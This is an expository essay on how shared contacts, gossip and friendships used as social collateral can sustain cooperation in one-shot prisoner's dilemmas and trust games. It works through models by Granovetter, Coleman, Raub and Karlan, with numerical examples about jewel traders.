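# Shared Contacts, Gossip and Cooperation in One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemmas

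## Meeting once among people who know each other

People often do business with someone they will never deal with again. Each side then has a reason to cheat, since the victim won't get a chance to retaliate. Some explanations of why such dealings can still be honest are based on the two sides' shared contacts. If the victim can tell these contacts what happened, the cheater may lose trade or friendships worth more than the gain from cheating. Economists and sociologists have modeled this idea but disagree about when and why it works.

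Suppose Anna, a jeweller, wants to buy a parcel of stones from Boris, a dealer from another city. They have not met before and will trade only once. They have two acquaintances in common, Clara and David, who see Anna often and buy from Boris every few months. Anna and Boris agree to post the payment and the stones on the same day. Anna can post a cheque that will bounce, and Boris can post inferior stones. Each must post before finding out what the other has sent.

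Game theorists model such a deal as a prisoner's dilemma. Each player either cooperates (here, sends what they promised) or defects. The table gives Anna's payoff first and Boris's second.

| | Boris cooperates | Boris defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Anna defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters: T = 5 for the temptation to cheat a cooperator, R = 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation, P = 1 for the punishment of mutual defection, and S = 0 for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. If Boris sends good stones, Anna gets 5 by cheating and 3 by paying. If he sends bad ones, she gets 1 by cheating and 0 by paying. Defection is better for her either way, so it is her dominant strategy, and the same reasoning holds for Boris. Both defect and get 1, though both could have had 3 by cooperating. The same result follows from any payoffs in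 the order T > R > P > S.

Often only one side has the chance to cheat. If Anna pays in advance, Boris alone decides whether the deal is honest, and the model becomes the trust game. Anna, the trustor, first chooses whether to pay. If she keeps her money, each of them gets 1. If she pays, Boris, the trustee, either honours her trust, which gives them 3 each, or abuses it, which gives him 5 and leaves her with 0. Anna foresees that he would do better by abusing her trust, so she keeps her money. Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) point out in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation* that the trustee would defect out of greed, while the trustor defects only out of fear. Reassuring news about Boris can therefore change Anna's choice. If p is the chance that he is honest, paying is worth 3p to her and keeping her money is worth 1, so she should pay whenever p is above one third. A good word from Clara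 might be enough to raise her estimate of p above that level. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good word about Boris's character would not by itself give Anna a selfish reason to cooperate, because she gains by cheating an honest Boris too.

### Three situations called "one-shot"

The phrase "one-shot" covers three situations, and reputation has a place in only one of them.

In an isolated encounter, nothing the players do can affect any later dealing with anyone. In *Economic Action and Social Structure*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1985) gave the familiar example of a traveller who leaves a tip in a roadside restaurant far from home. He noted that the two people did not know each other before, are unlikely to deal again, and are unlikely to have news of what they did reach anyone they might deal with in future. He thought that general morality could be the main restraint on cheating only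 in cases like this, and he doubted that it would hold even there if honesty required a large sacrifice. Writers offer two reasons for cooperating in an isolated encounter. One is kindness, meaning that a player cares what the other gets, and the other is correlation, meaning that two people who reason alike will tend to choose alike.

Many people cooperate in isolated encounters, at least in laboratories. Raub and colleagues report that experiments with one-shot trust games and prisoner's dilemmas clearly contradict the prediction that everyone will defect. Some theorists attribute this to concern for the other player, others to habits subjects have formed over a lifetime of repeated dealings. To show that shared contacts have a reputation effect, researchers therefore have to find more cooperation than already occurs between strangers.

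"One-shot" can also mean the known last round of a series. Suppose Anna and Boris have traded for ten years and both know that Friday's deal will be their last. On Friday they have no future deals with each other to lose, so both defect. Cooperating in the deal before Friday's then brings no benefit either, because both will defect on Friday anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal, back to the first. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games, Communities, and Networks*, sets out this backward induction and concludes that selfish players who know which round is the last will not cooperate, however many rounds there are.

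Anna and Boris are in neither position, because they meet once but Boris will go on selling to Clara and David. Only the third feature of Granovetter's tip has changed, since news of the deal can now reach people whose business Boris wants to keep. That alone changes his incentives. Cheating still brings him 5 instead of 3 today, but it may lose him sales later. The table leaves out those later dealings, so dominance in the table no longer settles what he should do. The same can be true of a last round. If Boris is dropping Anna as a customer but not retiring, his other customers can still hear about his final deal with her.

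### How the future can discipline the present

Economists compare a gain now with losses later using a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period's payoff relative to this one's. It can represent impatience or the chance that there will be a next period. Wolitzky notes that backward induction does not rule out cooperation when there is no end date that everybody knows, so the players do not have to live forever.

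The simplest way to use future payoffs as a threat is the trigger strategy, which is to cooperate until you learn of a defection and then stop. Suppose first that Boris and Clara meet repeatedly. If both always cooperate, each gets 3 in every period, for a total value of 3/(1 − δ). If Boris cheats, he gets 5 once and 1 in every later period, for a total value of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and cheating 9. With δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4. The threat fails if δ is below 1/2, where the two values are equal. This threshold is the one-time gain from cheating, T − R = 2, divided by T − P = 4.

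The threat is believable because, once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect and can do no better than defect too. But the same patient players could also defect from the start, and neither would do better by changing strategy alone. Cooperation is therefore possible, but the calculation doesn't establish whether people will cooperate.

Raub and colleagues consider it implausible that cooperation would collapse completely after a single deviation, such as one bad parcel. They also note a problem when people see results but not conduct. Clara may receive poor stones because Boris cheated or because he was unlucky with his own supplier. A buyer who never punishes encourages cheating, while one who punishes every poor result loses good trade, so the best punishment in such models is occasional and temporary. Theorists still use the trigger strategy because it is the harshest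 threat available. If it cannot sustain cooperation in every round, no milder threat can. They predict more cooperation where the condition on δ is easier to meet, without assuming that anyone consciously follows the strategy.

### Who can punish on the victim's behalf

Anna will not deal with Boris again, so she cannot carry out the threat herself. Others have to do it for her, and who can do so depends on the network, the pattern of links between people. A link may stand for trade, friendship or talk.

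The four people can be drawn at the corners of a square, with Anna at the top left, Clara at the top right, Boris at the bottom right and David at the bottom left. Each side links two people who know each other, so Anna and Boris have two shared contacts, Clara and David. The diagonal from Anna to Boris represents their one deal. There is no other diagonal because Clara and David do not know each other. The drawing contains two of the four triangles possible among four people, Anna–Boris–Clara and Anna–Boris–David.

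Closure, the degree to which a person's contacts know one another, is different from the number of contacts two people share. Closure is usually measured by the clustering coefficient, the fraction of pairs of a person's contacts who know each other. Anna's contacts form three pairs. Boris knows Clara and David, but Clara does not know David, so Anna's coefficient is 2/3. If Clara and David also knew each other, it would rise to 1 and all four triangles would be complete, but Anna and Boris would still have two shared contacts. If we instead remove the link between Anna and Boris from the original network, because a single deal hardly makes them acquaintances, the triangles disappear but the two shared contacts remain. Some network texts, including the lecture slides of Chugg (2014), add to the confusion by using "embeddedness" for the number of contacts that the two ends of a link share,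 a much narrower meaning than Granovetter's.

The contact has to be shared because a punisher must both hear about the cheating and have dealings with the cheater. Suppose that Boris cheats Anna. Clara knows them both, so she hears about it from Anna and can stop dealing with Boris. Eva knows only Anna. She also hears about it, but she buys nothing from Boris and so has nothing to withhold. Felix knows only Boris. He could take his business elsewhere, but he doesn't know about the cheating. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2009), in *Cooperation and Trust in Networks*, build the same requirement into a model of three players. Players 1 and 3 seldom meet, but each deals often with player 2. These two strong relationships can support trust between players 1 and 3 only if player 2 observes how their deal turned out and stops cooperating with whichever of them cheated.

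Two people who know each other can sometimes take the place of one shared contact. If Eva knows Felix, the story may travel from Anna to Eva to Felix, though later and perhaps less accurately. A shared contact, on the other hand, may never hear the story. Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review of research across several disciplines, stress that the networks through which people depend on one another only partly overlap with those through which they talk. Clara might buy from Boris every month but never discuss business with Anna, in which case Boris would have nothing to fear from her even though she knows them both.

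### What Granovetter and Coleman claimed

Two articles from the 1980s gave the subject its vocabulary. Granovetter's embeddedness argument was that concrete personal relations, and the networks they form, are mainly responsible for trust in economic life. Many economists instead explained honest dealing by clever contracts and institutions that leave cheaters worse off, while others, like many sociologists, explained it by norms that people have absorbed and follow automatically. In both explanations, it hardly matters whom a person knows. Granovetter considered a general reputation for reliability the least valuable source of information about a possible partner, followed by the word of a trusted informant who has dealt with the person, with one's own past dealings the most valuable. In a first and only deal, Anna has no past dealings with her partner to rely on, so her best available source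 is Clara.

He cautioned that personal relations may often be necessary for trust but do not guarantee it, and that they can make fraud easier. An embezzler must first win the confidence of those who control the accounts, and members of a bid-rigging ring must trust one another. As an example of trust working well, he cited the diamond exchange, where merchants who watch one another closely seal large deals with a handshake. But he also described the owner of a diamond company who had been defrauding a finance firm with invoices for sales that never took place. When an employee turned state's evidence, the owner hired someone to murder her.

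The sociologist James Coleman wanted to keep economists' assumption that people are rational and self-interested while accounting for the social structure around them. *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (Coleman, 1988) describes a person A who has relations with B and C. In an open structure, B and C do not know each other, so A can harm them both and carry on unless one of them is strong enough to punish A alone. In a closed structure, B and C know each other, so they can punish A together, or one can reward the other for doing it. Coleman concluded that "reputation cannot arise in an open structure" and that closure creates trustworthiness.

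If A is Boris, B is Anna and C is Clara, Coleman's triangle is the one in the square above. Saying that Boris's contacts Anna and Clara know each other is the same as saying that Clara is a shared contact of Anna and Boris. The two ideas differ only in larger groups, where one can ask whether Clara and David also need to know each other.

Neither article contains a formal model of deterrence, and the example they share doesn't show why people stay honest. Coleman described New York diamond merchants who intermarried, lived in the same part of Brooklyn and went to the same synagogues. A merchant who swapped a stone would presumably lose customers, but Coleman said he would lose his family, religious and community ties. People might stay honest because they fear losing future trade, or because these ties themselves serve as security for a promise.

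Later writers disagree about this and several other points. They disagree about whether Clara would punish at all, since giving up a good supplier over a wrong done to someone else costs her money. Some argue that she will do it only if people like David are watching her in turn. Writers also disagree about whether shared contacts are needed. Wolitzky shows that very patient players in a finite population can sustain cooperation even though they are anonymous and see only their own encounters, which is hard to reconcile with Coleman's insistence on closure. A further disagreement is about what shared contacts do when they help. *Network Control Effects on Trust* (Volker, Buskens and Raub, 2025) distinguishes learning, where Anna finds out from others what Boris is like, from control, where Boris behaves because others will find out about him. The two can look the same from outside, but only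 control gives a selfish Boris a reason to be honest.

The gossip may also never happen. Takács and colleagues observe that people are unlikely to speak ill of someone to that person's friend. If so, Clara's tie to Boris, which gives her power over him, also makes Anna less likely to complain to her about him.

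## The case that news of cheating deters it

The simplest argument for the deterrent effect of shared contacts treats them as customers whom a cheater could lose. Suppose that Boris gains an amount g by cheating Anna and that the two of them have k contacts in common. Each contact hears about the cheating with probability q, and each one who hears stops dealing with Boris, which costs him v. His average loss is then qv per contact and kqv altogether. If he cares only about his own profit, he will deal honestly when

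kqv ≥ g.

In the jewel deal, cheating gains Boris T − R = 2. Suppose each shared contact has a probability q = 0.5 of hearing about it, and each contact's custom is worth v = 1 to him. Each contact then adds 0.5 to his average loss, so it takes four to match his gain. Clara and David are too few, but they would be enough if they were certain to hear or if the custom of each were worth 2 to him, because doubling k, q or v has the same effect on his loss.

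Boris's average loss doesn't depend on whether the contacts hear independently. It would be the same if Anna either told everyone at one dinner or told nobody, as long as each contact's chance of hearing stayed the same.

Independence does matter if the contacts buy nothing from Boris and can only carry the story to someone who does. Suppose that he hopes to supply a wholesaler, Greta, whose contract is worth V to him, and that his shared contacts with Anna are friends who also know Greta. One report is enough to lose him the contract, and a second report costs him nothing more. If each friend independently passes the story on with probability q, the chance that nobody does is (1 − q)^k. Boris will then deal honestly when

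(1 − (1 − q)^k)V ≥ g.

The table compares his average loss in the two cases, with q = 0.5, v = 1 for each customer and V = 2.5 for Greta's contract.

| Shared contacts | Loss if each is a customer | Loss if each can only tell Greta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.34 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 2.49 |

Four customers are enough to at least match a gain of 2, and so are three friends who might talk to Greta. Each extra customer adds 0.5 to Boris's loss, whereas the first friend adds 1.25 and the fourth only 0.16. The loss from friends talking can never exceed the value of the contract, so if the contract were worth 1.9, no number of friends could deter Boris. Anyone who predicts that more shared contacts will mean more honesty therefore has to specify whether those contacts can withhold something themselves, as customers can, or can only pass on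 the news.

### How fast the news travels

When Boris loses a customer, he loses the deals they would have made later, so v depends on how soon the customer finds out. Raub and Weesie (1990), in *Reputation and Efficiency in Social Interactions*, built this into a model of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Raub (2017), in *Rational Models*, described it as probably the first game-theoretic model of network effects in a social dilemma. The model compares groups that differ only in what their members know. When interactions are atomized, players know only the outcomes of their own games. When interactions are perfectly embedded, players also learn immediately how their partners have treated others, and when they are imperfectly embedded, players learn this after a delay.

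Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, found no significant rise in cooperation when they tested the model in a laboratory, but their restatement of it explains the mechanism clearly. Each group has six people, and in each period everyone plays with two of the other five, chosen at random. Everyone follows the trigger strategy, so they stop cooperating with anyone they know has cheated. The chance that another period follows, w, serves as the discount factor.

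With the payoffs of the jewel deal and w = 0.6, someone who always cooperates earns 3 from each of two games per period, for a total value of 6/(1 − 0.6) = 15. If everybody hears about cheating at once, someone who always defects gets 5 from each of his two partners in the first period and 1 per game after that, for a total of 10 + 3 = 13. If only his victims know, he can get 5 from each of the other five people the first time he meets them. Some of those first meetings come late, but his total is still 17.5. Cooperating is therefore better than always defecting only when news spreads. Cooperation becomes possible at w = 1/2 in the embedded group and at w = 5/7 in the atomized one.

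The difference arises because the news reaches other people before they next meet the cheater. If π is the chance that a given pair meets in a given period (0.4 in this example), the atomized group needs

w ≥ (T − R)/((T − P) − (1 − π)(R − P)).

If everyone plays with everyone else in every period, π is 1 and the threshold falls to 1/2, the same as with perfect information. News doesn't help here because a defector would have cheated all his partners before any of them could warn another. At π = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.91, and it approaches 1 as π approaches zero, while with instant news it stays at 1/2. People who hardly ever meet twice are barely protected by their own memories, so the information argument is strongest for one-shot encounters.

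Raub takes the extreme case from the economist David Kreps, in which a seller meets a new buyer in every round. If each buyer reliably knows what happened in earlier rounds, the buyers can all refuse to trust a seller who has cheated any of them. The seller then faces the same threat as from a single permanent customer, and the threshold is again 1/2.

Delay weakens this threat in two ways, because the punishment starts later and the seller can cheat more people in the meantime. In Kreps's setting, suppose that news takes d rounds to arrive, where d = 1 means that the next buyer already knows. A seller who cheats once will be shut out after d rounds whatever he does next, so he may as well cheat everyone until then. He gets 5 in each of d rounds and 1 in every later round, compared with 3 in every round if he is honest. Honesty is at least as good when

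w^d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2.

The lowest sufficient w is 0.50 when d = 1, 0.71 when d = 2, 0.79 when d = 3 and 0.84 when d = 4. A seller with an 80 percent chance of continuing from each round to the next would stay honest if news took three rounds to arrive, but not if it took four. Raub and Weesie similarly concluded that, in imperfectly embedded groups, longer time lags generally make the conditions for cooperation more restrictive.

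### Two buyers and one seller

The smallest network that can show the effect has two people who deal with the same third person and may or may not talk to each other. *Strategic Network Formation, Games on Networks, and Trust* (Raub, Frey and Buskens, 2014) analyses this triad using the trust game. In this example, which leaves Anna out for now, Clara and David are the trustors, who decide whether to buy, and Boris is the trustee, who decides whether to send good stones. In every round Boris deals with one trustor and then the other. Another round follows with probability w.

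If Clara and David do not exchange information, Boris can cheat Clara without losing David. Trust is then possible only if w is at least 1/2, as in any relationship between two people on their own. If w is 0.4, Boris would cheat either of them, so neither buys from him.

Now suppose that Clara and David tell each other everything, including what happened earlier in the same round. Boris's best opportunity to cheat is the last deal of a round, because if he cheats in the first, his second partner will already know. Staying honest with both is worth 6/0.6 = 10. If he is honest in the first deal and cheats in the second, he gets 3 + 5 = 8 in that round and 2 in every later round, a total of 9.33. If he cheats in the first deal, his total is only 7.33. He therefore stays honest, although w is still 0.4.

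In general, he gains T − R once and loses R − P with each of two people in every later round. Those later losses have a total value of 2(R − P)w/(1 − w). Setting them against the gain gives the condition that Raub and colleagues prove:

w ≥ (T − R)/((T − P) + (R − P)).

With these payoffs the threshold is 1/3, so exchanging information makes full trust possible for values of w from 1/3 up to 1/2.

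The same reasoning covers any number k of informed people whom Boris would otherwise meet in every round. The value of their future business is k(R − P)w/(1 − w), so he stays honest when

w ≥ (T − R)/((T − R) + k(R − P)).

The threshold for w is 1/2 when k = 1, 1/3 when k = 2 and 1/5 when k = 4. Here k includes the victim if the victim would otherwise have come back. The formula is the same as the opening calculation, except that it derives the value of each customer's future business from w. That value is v = (R − P)w/(1 − w), which equals 1 when w is 1/3. If each contact hears of the cheating only with probability q, kq replaces k, so four contacts who each have an even chance of hearing deter cheating as well as two who are certain to hear.

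Anna will never buy from Boris again, so only Clara and David count, and k is 2. But the threshold of 1/3 applies to her deal only if Boris's business with Clara and David is secure. Suppose that w is 0.4 and that Clara and David both hear from Anna but not from each other. Boris would cheat each of them anyway, so they do not buy from him, and he has no business to lose by cheating Anna. If w is at least 1/2, each of these relationships can survive on its own, whether or not Clara and David know each other. Between 1/3 and 1/2, the relationships survive only if the two know each other, so in this model Coleman's closure is necessary only in that range.

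The thresholds also depend on Boris being able to cheat only one person before the others find out. If he dealt with Clara and David at the same moment, he could cheat both, doubling his gain to 2(T − R). He would lose no more future business than before, so the threshold would go back to 1/2 even if the two told each other everything. The same happens in Corten and colleagues' group when everyone meets in every period. Having many shared contacts is therefore little protection against someone who plans to cheat them all at once and then leave.

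Two extensions bring the model closer to ordinary trade. The first covers games in which Anna also needs a reason not to send a bad cheque. Raub, Buskens and Frey (2013), in *The rationality of social structure*, extended the analysis to a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. The threat works on Anna in the same way if she values her dealings with Clara and David. Raub also describes a model by Buskens in which a seller deals with one buyer for a while and then moves on to another, the temptation to cheat varies from deal to deal, and each buyer has some probability of informing the next. Buyers can trust the seller up to a certain level of temptation, which is higher when the network among buyers is denser or the present buyer is more likely to pass information on. This fits the observation that people will trust someone with a small order but not a large one.

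The effect can also survive a known last round. Raub reports another model by Buskens, in which a seller deals with two buyers for a fixed number of rounds. There is a small chance that the seller gains nothing by cheating, and the buyers cannot tell whether this is so. A seller who would gain by cheating can hide this by dealing honestly, because a single fraud would reveal it. He therefore has a reason to be honest in the early rounds, and the buyers, knowing this, have a reason to trust him. Later, both sides begin to choose at random, and trade stops after the first fraud or refusal. The early period of honest trade lasts longer if the buyers are likely enough to inform each other.

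### What a link is worth

If talking to each other makes trade possible, Clara and David should be willing to pay for a link that lets them talk. In the triad model, the players can create this link before the first round at a total cost of τ. Either each buyer pays half, in which case the link forms only if both agree, or the seller pays the whole cost.

With w = 0.4 again, each buyer gets 1 per round without the link, because there is no trade, and 3 per round with it. The difference is worth (R − P)/(1 − w) = 2/0.6 = 3.33 in total, which is the most either buyer would pay for the link. Boris gains the same amount from each buyer, so he would pay up to 6.67. Raub and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds, because buyers without a link may still be able to trade with a seller who cheats only some of the time. The link would then be worth less.

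Suppose the link costs τ = 6. The buyers will pay 3 each, and Boris would also be willing to pay the full 6 himself. But if David gained only 1 per round from an honest deal, the link would be worth 1.67 to him, and he would refuse to pay his half. The buyers' arrangement would then fail, even though the link was worth more to all three together than it cost. Boris would still be willing to pay for it himself.

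Boris pays for his customers to share information about him because their ability to punish him makes them willing to buy. In *Investments in and returns on network embeddedness*, Frey, Buskens and Corten mention online traders who pay for reputation platforms, banks that set up systems for sharing information, and people who introduce their friends to each other. In *Boosting trust by facilitating communication*, Frey adds that a seller who pays to connect his customers can also signal that he is trustworthy by nature. If Boris offers to put Anna in touch with his regular customers, she may conclude that he has nothing to hide, whether or not they could punish him.

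Raub and colleagues predict that people will invest in a network mainly when the trust problem is neither small nor large. At w = 0.6, each buyer can keep Boris honest alone and has no need to pay for information. At w = 0.2, even two informed buyers cannot deter him, so the money would be wasted. This prediction is testable, and it does not follow from a general belief that networks are beneficial. It also makes field data harder to interpret, since people may have formed their links because they expected to trade.

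### Conditions for the threat to work

All of these results require future dealings that are worth keeping. A seller has little to lose if he is about to retire or can replace Clara with an equally good customer the next day. In the opening formula, v is the value of keeping Clara's custom minus the value of the best alternative, so it can be small even if she buys a great deal. The threat would therefore be weaker in a large city with many buyers who have never heard of Boris.

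The news also has to be true. Raub and colleagues assume no errors in the triad, but the opening formula can include them. Let f be the chance that a contact hears a false story and leaves Boris although he was honest. Cheating then raises his risk of losing that contact only from f to q, and the condition for honesty becomes k(q − f)v ≥ g. With q = 0.5 and f = 0.1, he needs five shared contacts with Anna instead of four. If contacts hear bad stories equally often whether or not he cheats, no number of shared contacts will deter him.

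Corten and colleagues describe a worse possibility under trigger strategies, in which cooperation can break down throughout the group when everyone hears about an accidental defection. If people knew only about their own games, the accident would damage just one relationship. Sharing information therefore increases the harm from mistakes as well as the penalty for cheating. People also may not report honestly or at all. Raub notes that passing on news may be a burden and that buyers who compete with each other may have reasons to mislead.

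Contacts who hear the truth must also act on it. In the original example, if only half of them would leave Boris, he needs to share eight contacts with Anna to be deterred. But contacts do have a reason to leave under the information argument. Under the trigger strategy, once Boris has cheated anyone, Clara expects him to cheat her too, so leaving him is her best choice and not a sacrifice for Anna's sake. More generally, Raub points out that rational players have sufficient incentive to punish when the threat is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that carrying it out is in each player's interest at the time.

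The weak point in this argument is Clara's expectation. She may think that Boris cheated Anna because Anna was never coming back, and that he will keep treating a regular customer well. If she thinks so, she learns nothing from the fraud about her own next parcel and has no selfish reason to leave. Leaving can be rational for her if everyone expects the relationship to collapse, but the equilibrium does not explain why they would expect this.

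Another limitation is that the thresholds contain only the trustee's payoffs. Under the model, Anna should pay Boris in advance whenever his future business is valuable enough to keep him honest, whether she stands to lose 1 or 100 if he cheats her. Raub and colleagues consider this a problem, because in experiments trustors are more willing to trust when they have less to lose. The model leaves out Anna's uncertainty about what kind of person Boris is and how he weighs the future. If she were unsure of either, she would sensibly care how much she could lose.

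Finally, Boris must know that his contacts are also Anna's. In the triad, all the players know whether the link exists. In real life, Boris may not know that David is her friend. David may then stop buying from him, but Boris could not have considered that loss when he decided to cheat. Anna can let him know about the friendship by mentioning David before they trade. She could even deter Boris by mentioning a customer of his whom she barely knows, as long as he believes that she would tell that customer if he cheated.

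## The case that friendships act as collateral

Suppose that Clara never buys stones from Boris. She has no business to withhold from him, but if she is his friend, he may still not want to lose her. *Trust and Social Collateral* (Karlan, Mobius and colleagues, 2009) builds a theory of trust on this possibility. In the theory, a borrower's friendships secure his promise to repay as a house secures a mortgage, because he loses the friendships if he breaks the promise.

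This argument works even if Boris never trades with anyone again, so it has no discount factor and no threshold for one. It still overlaps with the information argument, because Karlan and colleagues let the value of a link represent either the pleasures of friendship or the present value of future business. The two arguments differ more in the role of shared contacts, who here vouch for the borrower and may have to pay if he defaults.

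Karlan and colleagues borrow an example from Coleman. A Norwegian shipowner needed to get his ship out of an Amsterdam yard, which wanted £200,000 in cash before releasing it. Waiting until after the weekend would have cost him at least £20,000. He telephoned a banker at Hambros in London, who sent a telex asking a bank in Amsterdam to pay the yard. The Amsterdam bank had no connection with the shipowner, but if he had defaulted, it could have asked the London banker for compensation, and the London banker could presumably have recovered the money from the shipowner.

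### A loan in five stages

Suppose Boris wants to borrow a necklace from Anna for one evening to show a customer. No court will make him return it, and he has no cash to leave as a deposit.

1. Boris finds that Anna has a necklace he could use. It is worth V to her. Everyone in the network knows V and knows who wants to borrow from whom.
2. Boris publicly proposes a set of payments that people will make if he fails to return it. He might promise to pay Clara, for example, and ask Clara to promise to pay Anna. If anyone involved refuses, there is no loan.
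3. Boris makes his profit from the necklace, then either returns it or sells it for V.
4. Everyone sees whether he returned it. If he didn't, the promised payments fall due, and each person pays in full or not at all. Anyone who doesn't pay loses the friendship of the person they owed.
5. Everyone enjoys the friendships they have left.

The second-stage payments can be an unspoken understanding about who is responsible if a borrower defaults. In the fourth stage, nobody will pay more to keep a friendship than it is worth to them, so a promise is believable only up to the value of the friendship behind it.

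Suppose first that Anna and Boris are friends, their friendship is worth 2 to each of them, and they know nobody else. Boris can borrow a necklace worth up to 2 from Anna. If the necklace were worth 3, he would gain more by selling it than he would lose by ending the friendship.

Now add Clara, whose friendship with Boris is worth 3 and whose friendship with Anna is worth 4. Boris promises to pay Clara 3, and Clara promises to pay Anna 3. Boris would pay rather than lose a friendship worth 3, and Clara would pay rather than lose one worth 4. Clara breaks even because she passes on what she receives. The route through Clara therefore supports min(3, 4) = 3, the value of its weaker link. With the 2 from the direct friendship, Boris can borrow up to 5.

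In the case closest to a one-shot encounter, Anna and Boris are strangers with two shared contacts, Clara and David. Clara's friendships have the same values as before. David's friendship with Boris is worth 2 to each of them, and his friendship with Anna is worth 1 to each. Clara can vouch for min(3, 4) = 3 and David for min(2, 1) = 1, so Anna can safely lend Boris a necklace worth up to 4, even though they have never met before and will never meet again.

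The same device would work for a swap in which both sides can cheat. Suppose that in their original deal, Anna and Boris each promise to pay the other m through Clara and David after cheating. If both cheat, the payments cancel out. With an honest partner, cheating then brings 5 − m and honesty brings 3. With a partner who cheats, honesty brings m and cheating brings 1. If m is more than 2, honesty is the better choice whatever the other does. Friendships that can carry a payment of 4 in either direction are more than enough, provided that everyone can see who cheated.

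### Why the weakest link sets the limit

David's friendship with Boris is worth 2 but counts for only 1. If Boris promised him 2, Boris would have more to lose, but the two of them might then gain by cheating Anna together. Karlan and colleagues explain the problem with a more extreme case, in which the borrower has a cousin who doesn't know the lender. Boris tells Anna that if he keeps the necklace, he will owe his cousin more than it is worth, and that his cousin will be angry if he doesn't pay. This is an equilibrium by the usual standards of game theory. But the cousin gets nothing if Boris is honest, so Boris can offer him a share of the proceeds, and the two of them can steal the necklace together.

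Karlan and colleagues therefore count only arrangements that such side deals cannot undermine. One can test this by listing everyone who might join Boris in a theft and adding up the value of the friendships that the group would lose with people outside it. The table does this for the two strangers with two shared contacts. The last column adds a friendship worth 1 between Clara and David.

| Who joins the theft | Loss if Clara and David are strangers | Loss if Clara and David are friends |
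|---|---|---|
| Boris alone | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Boris and Clara | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 |
| Boris and David | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| Boris, Clara and David | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

If Clara and David are strangers, Boris and David are the group with the least to lose by stealing. They could steal a necklace worth 4.5, lose friendships worth 4 and share the remaining 0.5. No group gains by stealing a necklace worth 4 or less, so the friendships can secure one worth up to 4.

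This figure matches the earlier sum of weakest links because of a theorem that Ford and Fulkerson proved in 1956. Imagine each friendship as a pipe whose width is its value. The maximum flow is the most water that can run from Boris to Anna, and the theorem states that it equals the smallest total width of pipe that one would have to cut to separate them completely. Each possible gang corresponds to one way of cutting the network, so the amount a person can borrow equals the maximum flow from borrower to lender. When routes share a link, they also share its capacity, so simply adding up every route would give too large a figure.

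The last column bears on Coleman's claim about closure. A friendship between Clara and David raises the limit from 4 to 5 because it connects Clara's 1 of unused credit with Anna to David's 1 of unused credit with Boris. But it wouldn't raise the limit if Boris's own friendships were what limited both routes.

### Counting friends and weighing them

An earlier working paper of the same title, *Trust and Social Collateral* (Mobius and Szeidl 2007), describes when counting shared contacts is enough to tell how much two people can trust each other with. If every friendship is worth 1 and only routes of one or two friendships can carry promises, two strangers can trust each other with an amount equal to the number of friends they share, and two friends with that amount plus 1.

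When friendships differ in value, having more shared friends doesn't always support a larger loan. One shared friend whose links to both sides are worth 5 supports a loan of 5, while four shared friends who are each worth 1 to Boris and 10 to Anna support only 4. The average strength of the links isn't a reliable guide either, because a route carries only as much as its weaker link. If both links are worth 2, the route carries 2. If each is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3, the average link is still worth 2, but the route carries 3 only when both links are strong, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. Mobius and Szeidl conclude that more variation in the strength of friendships lowers trust, and they suggest this is one reason surveys find less trust in ethnically mixed places.

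Boris also can't pledge the same friendship twice. Mobius and Szeidl extend the model to several loans at once and find that everyone can borrow what they want only if the network can secure all the loans together. Boris's two friendships are worth 5 in all, so they can secure at most 5 across all his outstanding loans. A lender who didn't know about his other loans would overestimate the security he could offer. And if he could never raise more than 3.5, Anna could safely lend him only 3.5, however much his friendships were worth to him.

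The assumption that everyone can see what happened can be relaxed. Karlan and colleagues also analyse a case in which a third party may steal the necklace and nobody can check Boris's story. Suppose the chance of theft is 10 percent, and Boris could sell a necklace for only half its value. For a necklace worth 7, he could agree to pay Anna 0.35 if he returns it and 3.85 if he reports it stolen. The difference is 3.5, exactly what he would get by selling it, so he gains nothing by lying. Anna receives 0.70 on average, which covers her expected loss. The larger payment is within the limit of 4 if we ignore the small chance that a friendship ends for some other reason. Strangers with 4 of social collateral between them can therefore lend each other something worth 7, because the borrower could sell it for only half that amount.

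### Dense networks and loose ones

Sociologists disagree about whether it is better to have friends who know each other. Coleman argued for closure, where they do. Ronald Burt argued for loose networks, because people who bridge the gaps in them can reach more information and resources. Karlan and colleagues think both are right, but about different kinds of exchange.

Suppose every friendship is worth 1. In a loose network, Boris has two friends, each of whom has one other friend. He can borrow something worth up to 1 from any of these four people. In a dense network, his two friends are friends with each other and have no other friends besides Boris. He can borrow from only two people, but each will lend him up to 2, 1 because of their own friendship with him and 1 because the other friend vouches for him.

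Whether the loose or the dense network is better for him depends on what he needs to borrow. Suppose each loan earns him 1, three quarters of the things he needs are worth less than 1, and the rest are worth between 1 and 2. The four people in the loose network can each meet three quarters of his needs, for a score of 3, while the two in the dense network can each meet all of them, for a score of 2. If only a quarter of his needs were worth less than 1, the loose network would score 1 and the dense one would still score 2. The loose network is therefore more useful for small favours and information, and the dense one for valuable goods such as diamonds.

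A friend can help someone get a job by mentioning a vacancy, which is a small favour, or by giving a reference, which is useful only if the employer can believe it. A poor candidate who would gain 3 from being hired could offer a friend up to 3 for a false recommendation, so the employer should believe the friend only if the friend values their relationship with the employer at 3 or more. Karlan and colleagues infer that strong ties should matter most in skilled jobs, where a bad hire is expensive. They point to Granovetter's 1970s survey of white-collar workers, who had used contacts to find fewer than half of the jobs paying under $10,000 but more than three quarters of those paying over $25,000. That pattern fits the theory, but it may instead reflect well-paid people having more useful contacts.

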